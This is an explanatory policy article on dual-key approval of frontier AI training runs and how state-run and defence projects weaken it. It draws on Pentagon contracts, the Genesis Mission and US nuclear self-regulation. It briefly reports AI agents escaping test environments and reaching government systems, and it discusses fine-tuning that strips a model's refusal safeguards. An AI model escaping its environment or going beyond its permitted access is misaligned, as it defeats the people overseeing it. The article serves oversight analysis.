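# State-run frontier AI projects and the defence exemption in dual-key approval of training runs

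## Dual-key approval and why a government's own project weakens it

Dual-key approval is a proposed rule for the most powerful AI systems. Before training such a system, a developer would need consent from both a regulator in the country where the work takes place (the home key) and a body or team of foreign inspectors outside that country's control (the international key). The rule is much less secure when the developer is the government itself rather than a private company, because the home regulator then answers to the same people as the project does, and because governments often refuse to let foreigners examine military work. No dual-key system for AI exists, so the evidence on how one would fare comes from draft texts and from other fields, above all nuclear energy and chemical weapons, where states have had to decide how much of their own military work outsiders may see.

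### Training runs, and why approval would come first

Today's AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how they respond to an input. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which includes later fine-tuning as well as the first pass over a large body of data. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the largest known run, which produced Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown roughly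 fivefold a year since 2020. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted, so the size that qualifies rises over time. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points to several properties that make computing power convenient to regulate. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the data centres that supply it are hard to hide. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. These properties don't make FLOP a good measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model is trained, so regulators use the size of the training run as a proxy.

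That same ignorance is the main argument for approval before training. If a dangerous ability is discovered only once the model exists, a check at release may come too late, as Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Before then, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a thief could take the parameters, the developer's own staff could misuse the model, or a sufficiently capable system might escape human control before its training had finished. Such an escape is less speculative than it once was. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, records AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems, though escaping a test is still some way from escaping during training. The argument for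 an early check is stronger in defence, because a military model may never be released publicly, in which case a rule that applies only at release would not cover it.

In Belfield's sketch, approval would develop out of a duty to notify. The developer tells the regulator about a planned run and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the builders of nuclear power plants do. The case covers what abilities the developer expects, how it will protect the parameters from theft and how it plans to test the model. Independent assessors comment on the case, and the regulator refuses approval if it is not satisfied that the risks are low enough. To find undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and auditors can detect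 this without seeing what the chip is computing.

Regulators already work this way in other fields. Belfield mentions rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators to license frontier developers before, during and after development. But a 2024 article on licensing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. Belfield argues that the cost of frontier training has already narrowed the field to five or ten firms, each making one or two such runs a year, and that smaller developers would fall below the threshold. This is reasonable, but it assumes, as Belfield openly says, that progress continues to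 come largely from bigger runs. If better algorithms made small runs dangerous, the threshold would either miss them or have to be lowered so far that it burdened many more people.

### What each key should catch

The home key guards against a company that cuts corners, overlooks a danger or conceals a run. A national regulator is well placed to deal with all three because it has legal power over the site and staff, can demand documents, and can call on the police and courts if the company refuses.

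The international key is meant to provide a second opinion, since even an honest and competent regulator will make mistakes, and to catch what the home regulator had a reason to let through. A country that gains from having the fastest AI industry has some incentive to hold its developers to a lower standard, and other countries know this. Belfield therefore expects states to want assurance that their rivals are not undercutting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future, so the main threat to an agreement comes from well-resourced governments rather than rogue firms. If that is right, the international key matters most when the developer is a state.

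Proposals for such a body usually start from nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for safeguarding nuclear material, inspects facilities to check that the material is not used in weapons, and promotes peaceful nuclear research. By Belfield's count in 2024, 178 of the 193 UN member states belonged to it. It can inspect and report, but as Wasil explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), it cannot punish violators itself and relies on the UN Security Council and individual states to do so.

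The IAEA verifies compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and was extended indefinitely by its parties in 1995. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties. The treaty gives nuclear-weapon states and all other states different duties, and only the latter must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

An "IAEA for AI" would not automatically hold a key. According to Wasil, the IAEA gathers and evaluates evidence but has no authority to intervene directly, whereas a body whose consent a state needed before it could begin would be considerably more powerful. Belfield's proposed agency would set standards and monitor compliance, but the national regulator would decide on each run. The agency's leverage would come from a companion agreement barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. That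 might work well against a country that has to buy its chips abroad, but it would presumably do much less against one that makes its own. The proposal closest to two real keys is the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve larger runs in writing, though its drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries whose current policy is easiest to document, lack even the home key. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required companies to notify the government of planned runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary arrangement by which developers may give the government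 access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing new models. That September, technology leaders met at the White House to agree on terms for the industry, which left companies to police themselves, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The United Kingdom has a respected testing body in its AI Security Institute, but the Commons committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee identifies several gaps, including controls on training and the power to halt a deployment.

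### Three situations and a small calculation

Suppose, then, that a dual-key rule existed. How much protection it gave would depend on who was asking for approval.

A private developer would face two reviewers, neither of whom works for it, as the rule assumes. A state-run project (one that the government owns, operates or directs, including work by a contractor under its orders) would face a regulator from the same government, and then the international body. With a defence exemption, it would face only that regulator, because the government has claimed that military or national security work is outside international review.

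A simple calculation shows how much these situations differ. It assumes that each reviewer misses the danger in an unsafe project one time in five, and that the reviewers err independently, so a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Both assumptions are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. For the two state-run situations, the calculation also assumes that the home regulator approves whatever its government submits.

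| Situation | Missed by home regulator | Missed by international body | Unsafe projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| State-run project | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| State-run project with defence exemption | 100% | No review | 100% |

These are shares of unsafe projects, not of all projects. Losing either key multiplies the share that gets through by five. If defence projects were exempt from international review but faced a home regulator as strict as the one a private company faces, 20% of the unsafe ones would also get through. The exemption lets all unsafe projects through in the last row only because the home regulator was already stopping none of them.

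Independence is the more doubtful of the two main assumptions. Both reviewers would probably read the same safety case and rely on many of the same tests, so a flaw in those tests would mislead them both. If the international body missed half of the unsafe projects that had already slipped past the home regulator, instead of a fifth, dual-key approval would let through 10% of unsafe projects. If it missed all of them, the figure would be 20%, and the private developer would be no better supervised than the state-run project in the table.

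The middle row assumes a home regulator that always approves, which is an extreme case. If the regulator instead caught unsafe government projects half as often as unsafe private ones, the figure would fall to 12%. If it always approved, but military secrecy caused foreign reviewers to miss half of the unsafe state-run projects, the figure would rise to 50%. Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe work. If each reviewer wrongly refuses one safe project in ten, again independently, 19% of safe projects will be blocked. A defence ministry that believes it is in a race will worry a lot about these refusals, and may well ask for an exemption in good faith.

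### A regulator that cannot refuse, and a rule that does not apply

The calculation combines two failures with different causes. First, the home regulator may not be independent of its government. Its head probably owes the job to the government of the day, and its budget comes from the same treasury as the project's. If the country's leaders have declared the project vital to national survival, an official who refuses consent is overruling them on the question they care about most. This is an inference from incentives, since no AI regulator has yet had to rule on its own government's frontier training run. Independence is also a matter of degree. For a project under the direct control of the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or disapprove the training of new models. Such a board would be harder to overrule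 than an official whom the president can dismiss. But Hastings-Woodhouse places the board within the project's leadership, and it would not reassure foreign governments, because they would have no seat on it.

The other failure lies in the scope of the rule. The international reviewers may be fully independent and very good at their work, but an exempt project never comes before them. Such exemptions are already common in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey partly because the laws it covers often do the same, with the European Union's AI Act as the clearest example. It also left them out because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules, and an outsider cannot tell whether such rules exist. Foreign governments therefore cannot know whether a defence project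 outside the ordinary law is under strict internal control or none at all.

The two failures also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. When a weak regulator approves its own government's project, there is still an application and a decision, and the international body must also approve the run. Under an exemption, there may be no application, and the international body may not learn that the run took place.

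Much then depends on who decides what counts as defence. If the state that invokes the exemption also judges whether its conditions hold (a self-judging exemption), the international body has no grounds to object. Defence work is harder to distinguish in AI than it might be in other fields because a frontier model, as the Commons committee observes, can serve many purposes. The computation that trains a military planning system may look just like the computation that trains a commercial assistant, with only the government's stated purpose or a contract to tell them apart. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence, might allow a government to centralise frontier development without formally nationalising the companies, though the feasibility of this is contested. Under a rule that exempted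 defence work, such a contract could remove a company's next training run from international review while the staff, chips and model stayed the same.

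## Frontier AI that governments build or commission today

Frontier AI projects run entirely by governments are still mostly proposals. The US government, whose programmes are the best documented, buys frontier models from private companies, asks for versions suited to its needs and trains its own specialised scientific models. There is no public evidence that it trains general-purpose models at the largest scale. Whether a dual-key rule should treat any of this work as state-run depends on how closely the government is involved in the training.

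A government is least involved when it is a customer, paying for access to a model that a company has already trained for the general market. A sponsor pays for or helps to shape a model, or a version of one, made for its own purposes, while a company does the training. An owner supplies the computers, so it physically controls whether a run can begin. An operator directs the people who do the training and decides what goes into it. One government can hold several of these roles at once, and can be a customer for one model and the operator of another.

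### The Pentagon as customer and sponsor

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps, for national security missions that the Pentagon did not specify. The sums are modest by industry standards. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, at least 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. At that size, the contract probably gives the Pentagon little say over what OpenAI trains next.

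The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025. ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil looks much like the commercial product in a more secure setting. It offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

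Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon also uses commercial models on classified networks, with different suppliers and security arrangements. One official, who pays privately for Anthropic's Claude, said they could do in 20 minutes with it at home what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression of the unclassified tools, but it gives little reason to think that the military is ahead of its suppliers' ordinary customers.

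The clearest evidence of the Pentagon acting as a sponsor is disputed. Through a freedom of information lawsuit, Biddle obtained an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract with a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that this was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. But Biddle had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the released files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told Biddle a few hours later to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated.

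It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but the Pentagon did propose it, since OpenAI's own explanation depends on that. The request matters for training approval because developers teach models when to refuse, mostly in the later stages of training. A government that limits how often a model may refuse is specifying the result of a training run, even if a company's engineers carry it out. This additional training may use very little computation compared with the original run, so a threshold set in FLOP could easily miss a change that removes many of the model's safeguards.

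### What happened when a supplier refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a similar demand. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a product from its systems. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). By September, officials told Vincent, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work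 to other companies' models.

Hegseth had used two laws to make the designation, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

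On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that letting the decision stand would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

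The quarrel was over how the military may use finished models, so an approval rule for training runs would not have resolved it. But it gives some idea of how much power a customer has. The Pentagon could stop buying and damage the company's business with others (Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars), but it did not gain control of Claude's parameters or of Anthropic's next training run. The dispute also shows a check that exists only when a private company does the work. Anthropic could refuse terms it thought unsafe and go to court over the consequences. If the government had trained the model itself, any objection would have had to come from its own staff or regulator.

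### The Genesis Mission

The most ambitious civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the US Department of Energy leads. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department also runs the country's nuclear weapons programme, through the National Nuclear Security Administration, and its 17 national laboratories include the three that design nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Because the same department oversees both civilian research and weapons work, any exemption for defence will be hard to define.

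According to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the programme by July 2026. But the first 278 team projects shared $293 million, or about $1 million each, so most of the $5 billion must be going elsewhere. The number of projects had reached 297 by October, when the Department of Energy gave another $159 million to 12 larger ones. Those described in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes and a system for running particle accelerators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of any kind.) These are scientific applications, and none resembles a frontier training run.

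The programme also lacks a large dedicated budget. Most of the department's early funding came from its ordinary research appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. The president's 2027 budget request included no direct funding for Genesis. A year after the launch, its director, Darío Gil, was still pressing Congress for more money, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

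Much of the computing power for the Genesis Mission comes from companies. The Department of Energy is linking its own supercomputers, experimental facilities and data into a single platform, according to its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025). In October 2026, 11 companies also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The credits let government researchers use the companies' machines, so an inspector who checked only government data centres would miss any training the researchers did on those machines.

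The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* shows the weapons agency's part most clearly. The team, which draws on all 17 laboratories, is producing versions of American companies' frontier models tuned for the department and the weapons agency. The government is at least a sponsor of this tuning and may be its operator. The team is also adapting and training specialised models for fields such as materials, chemistry and physics, using data from the laboratories' simulations and experiments. The government appears to be the operator of this work and to own the computers used for it. The team also develops the benchmarks for testing the models' safety and robustness, which may be sensible engineering but is not independent review.

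#### Genesis-Science-1

The closest the department has come to commissioning a large general model is Genesis-Science-1, which it announced with the American company Arcee AI in July 2026. Arcee's announcement, *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), describes a language model with around a trillion parameters, planned for release later that year. The parameters, also called weights, will be open, so anyone will be able to download and run the model.

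Arcee obtains the computing power, prepares the training data, trains the model and releases it. Scientists at the national laboratories supply material that has passed a government review, define research tasks, design tests and judge the results, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The department is therefore a sponsor with considerable influence over what the model learns, but it does not supply the computing power or run the training.

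A trillion parameters sounds like the frontier, but the training run is probably well short of it. A common rule of thumb puts a run's size at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. Arcee's announcements give no figure for either, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If the model used all trillion parameters on every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the run would take

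6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

about a quarter of Grok 4's total. Arcee's previous large model was sparse, meaning that it used only some of its parameters at a time. If the new one used a twentieth of them, the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's. An approval rule aimed at frontier runs would probably not apply.

What the laboratories do with the model afterwards may matter more. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, they want open weights so that they can keep a fixed version for years, adapt it to specialised fields and run it on their own systems. A weapons laboratory could therefore retrain the model on classified data without involving Arcee. Under the definition in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that retraining would be a separate training run, with the government as operator.

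### China and other governments

Some public institutions outside the United States have trained general-purpose language models themselves. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. In 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released Apertus, the larger version of which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, these runs took about 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, each around a hundredth of Grok 4's total. The Swiss team used a public supercomputer, but the Abu Dhabi institute rented Amazon's machines, so a government can operate a training run without owning the computers.

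China's best-known models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, are made by companies, but state-backed laboratories have also trained large models. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model. These projects show that Chinese state institutions could organise big training runs five years ago, but they are too old to show how close such institutions are to the frontier now.

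In July 2026 C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, reported that Chinese military researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence purposes. Learning from an existing model takes far less computation than training an equally capable one from scratch. A military programme that worked this way could gain useful abilities while staying below any threshold based on FLOP, and the frontier run it relied on would have taken place in another country, under that country's regulator. The report doesn't establish whether the Chinese armed forces also have a frontier project of their own.

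### Proposals for a national project

A much larger American programme has been under discussion since November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It is unclear what the programme would involve. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that the US government starts the project, consolidates private computing power and spends a share of national income comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

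They estimate that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 400 times Grok 4's total and about 10,000 times GPT-4's. They reach the figure by two routes:

- **Spending.** The Apollo programme took 0.8% of US GDP at its peak, equal to about $244 billion a year in 2025. Three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going on hardware that improves by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.
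- **Chip supply.** If Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend and the project took over most American AI chips, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading chip of 2023. In 100 days these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Power would be less of an obstacle than one might expect. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

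Berg and Ho present this as an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast that the project will happen. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for it but also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also tend to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large run, and more money can shorten that process only so far. The date has since become harder to defend, because the spending was supposed to start in 2025 and no programme of that size exists. The $5 billion committed to Genesis is about 2% of one year's spending at Apollo scale. The part of the estimate that has held up best is that simply pooling the country's AI chips would give the project four or five times as much computing power as the largest private developer had.

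There are good reasons to doubt that the government would take over the industry outright. It would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world, or separate their AI laboratories from businesses that depend on them. OpenAI was seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. A takeover would meet fierce legal resistance and end the competition that many American policymakers credit for their country's lead.

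Taking over the companies may also be unnecessary. The government could get most of what it wants without owning them, by putting its own officials inside them, demanding seats on their boards, requiring its approval for large runs or commissioning military models under contract. This argument is persuasive for ordinary times but weaker for a war or a sudden crisis, when governments do accept the drawbacks of a takeover, as the United States did in 2008 when it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But if the argument is right, the usual form of state-run AI will be a private company under heavy government direction, which is harder for a treaty to define than a government laboratory.

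### The White House Accord

The main American safety agreement for frontier AI does nothing to fill the gap. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control: monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

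All of these duties fall on companies. A national laboratory or ministry has no board of directors in the ordinary sense, and none of the four layers covers an agency that trains or modifies a model itself. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open the possibility of laws later. It would have some indirect effect on the military versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, because the companies that trained the underlying models have signed it. Arcee, the developer of the large model that the Energy Department has commissioned, has not signed.

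### Which arrangements a treaty would have to call state-run

An approval treaty could define a state-run project as one in which the government can decide that a particular training run will take place, or what the resulting model must be able to do. This would work better than a definition based on who pays, which would cover far too much. All four companies with Pentagon contracts from 2025 would qualify, though each sells mainly to other customers. A definition based on who owns the computers would cover too little, since a government can rent machines or use a company's credits. The table applies the first definition to the arrangements described above.

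| Arrangement | Government's role | State-run? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models on GenAI.mil | Customer | No |
| A company's model retrained to a military specification | Sponsor | The retraining is, the original run is not |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Sponsor | Borderline |
| Scientific models trained by the national laboratories | Owner and operator | Yes, though probably too small to need approval |
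| A "Manhattan Project" for AI | Owner and operator, or contractors under its orders | Yes |

Genesis-Science-1 is borderline because the department shapes the tasks and tests while Arcee controls the run. If Arcee could go ahead without the department, the project would be private work with a government partner. If the department could order changes to the training or cancel it, a treaty should probably treat the project as state-run. Outsiders would need to see the contract to know which case applies, and they usually could not see it for a classified project.

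Retraining a model to a military specification is more troublesome. If the treaty counted the whole model as military, a company could avoid review by putting its next frontier run under a defence sponsor. If the treaty exempted only exclusively military models, as European AI law does, the commercial originals would still be covered because the public uses them too, but a separate retraining run on a classified network might not be. An inspector could have approved the original model because of safeguards that the military version no longer has.

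## How the US nuclear weapons complex was left to regulate itself

The US Department of Energy, which leads the Genesis Mission, has made the country's nuclear weapons and regulated its own safety since 1977. Earlier agencies did both from 1947. This long record of a government holding the home key to its own dangerous project is a partial test of the earlier assumption that such a regulator approves whatever its government submits. The record of self-regulation is poor, but the department did lose some disputes over safety, usually to a body with legal power over it rather than one that could only advise.

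### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. The commission made nuclear weapons, mostly through industrial contractors. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and licensing its reactors. The commission's own sites needed no licence. Section 110 of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act exempted from licensing any facility that a contractor built or ran "under contract with and for the account of" the commission, so the agency that ordered plutonium also oversaw the companies that made it. The exemption is still law, and the government began using it in a new way in 2025.

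By the early 1970s many critics thought that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and police it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission in two and gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons work, along with the old commission's dealings with the military, went to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The reform addressed the conflict of interest in commercial power but left weapons work under an agency that regulated itself.

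The NRC did gain authority over a few of the department's own facilities. The U.S. Code's list includes some demonstration reactors and some stores for highly radioactive waste, but no plant that makes warheads. An environmental group argued in court that the government's nuclear waste programme needed an NRC licence. According to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Energy Research & Dev. Admin* (1978), a law reporter's summary of the case, the judge ruled for the government on that claim.

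### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads from 1952. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside the site, and the Atomic Energy Commission then traced much of it to leaking drums of waste. The officials who supervised the contractor's safety worked for the agency that needed the warheads, and for decades no outside regulator had clear authority to overrule them.

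Self-regulation began to weaken in 1984, when a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the laws on hazardous waste and clean water applied to Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant. The ruling gave environmental regulators a stronger legal basis for acting at weapons sites. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, which made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Production stopped that year and never resumed. The plant's contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no department officials. Cleaning up the site took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

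Rocky Flats was among the worst sites and doesn't represent all of them, but it fairly illustrates how self-regulation failed. The department had safety rules and people to apply them, but those people were also responsible for delivering warheads. Outsiders could intervene only where a law Congress had written for other purposes applied to the plant.

### A board that advises but cannot refuse

By then the Cold War was winding down, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made Congress less willing to trust the department's assurances. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency led by up to five experts whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Board covers about 100 facilities at ten sites and has about 110 staff, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a September 2025 review by the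 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The Board has wide powers to investigate. Under the law reproduced in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), it can station inspectors at sites, see classified information, subpoena witnesses and require the energy secretary to send it reports. It must review the design of a new defence nuclear facility before construction begins, but nothing it does or fails to do in that review may delay or prevent construction. The Board's role is to advise the secretary, whom the statute describes as the "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

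Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board no power to block work. The Board publishes recommendations, the secretary of energy must answer them in writing, and the Board reports to Congress each year on any that remain unresolved. This was probably a deliberate compromise, since a licensing body could have halted work that the government considered vital to deterrence. The Board also has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves, although it can see information about them when its other work requires it. A comparable reviewer of a military AI project could inspect the data centre but would have no role in judging whether the model was dangerous.

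Such advice can be valuable. GAO notes that in January 2024 the Board found that Los Alamos had not analysed some accidents that could happen while radioactive material was being moved around the site, such as a vehicle going off a cliff, and recommended better controls. But the secretary can reject the Board's recommendations, and the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The Board then asked for annual reports on improvements there, and in April 2026 the department missed the deadline for one.

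### The outside regulator that never arrived

In the 1990s the department came close to giving up its regulatory role. In 1995 an advisory committee it had set up recommended that outside bodies take over nearly all safety regulation at its nuclear sites. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, agreed in principle a year later and proposed handing the work to the NRC in stages over about a decade.

Under O'Leary's successor, the plan shrank to a pilot. NRC staff assessed three sites as though they might one day license them: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a pool at Savannah River that stored used fuel from reactors elsewhere. The NRC concluded that it could regulate them largely under its existing rules. The department concluded from the same pilot that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption. It also pointed to unsettled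 questions, such as whether the department or its contractor should hold the licence, and it dropped the plan in 1999.

The Safety Board had also advised Congress against adding a regulator at defence sites, advice that protected the Board's own position. The pilot had covered fairly easy cases, since none of the three facilities made weapons. Outside regulation might have been much harder at a warhead plant, but nobody tried it there. Congress could still have imposed it, but largely left the decision to the department that would have been regulated.

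### The Safety Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board has since lost much of its remaining influence. It needs three members for a quorum and fell below that in January 2025, when its chair left. The acting chair's term ended on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (Nuclear News, 2025). The acting chair could not stay on because of a reform Congress passed in 2019, partly to remove members who worked badly together. It barred members from serving past their terms unless their departure would cost the Board its quorum, and the Board had already lost its quorum. Officials told GAO that after a year without a quorum, the Board can no longer issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer.

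The DNFSB's access to information deteriorated soon afterwards. Summers (2025), then the acting chair, told Congress that the department had refused no requests in the first half of 2025. For the second half, the DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal refusal. In the first half of 2026 the department refused eight requests outright, and in July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its difficulties were "the most significant in its history".

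Some of the refusals ended arrangements that had worked for years. The department's weapons agency shut Board staff out of a regular call about safety at its sites. It redacted reports from the Nevada test site, removing material it considered unrelated to defence nuclear facilities but the Board considered relevant to safety. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, the agency had permanently exempted two projects from basic nuclear safety requirements. When the Board asked for the technical reviews behind these exemptions, the agency replied that they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The Board also could not review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

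The department usually defended its refusals by saying that the material was preliminary or outside the Board's remit. Several refusals relied on a memorandum its leaders issued on 10 March. Lee (2026) asked for a response within 30 days to the Board's concerns about the memorandum, but had received none when the July report went to Congress. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access in Nevada in November.

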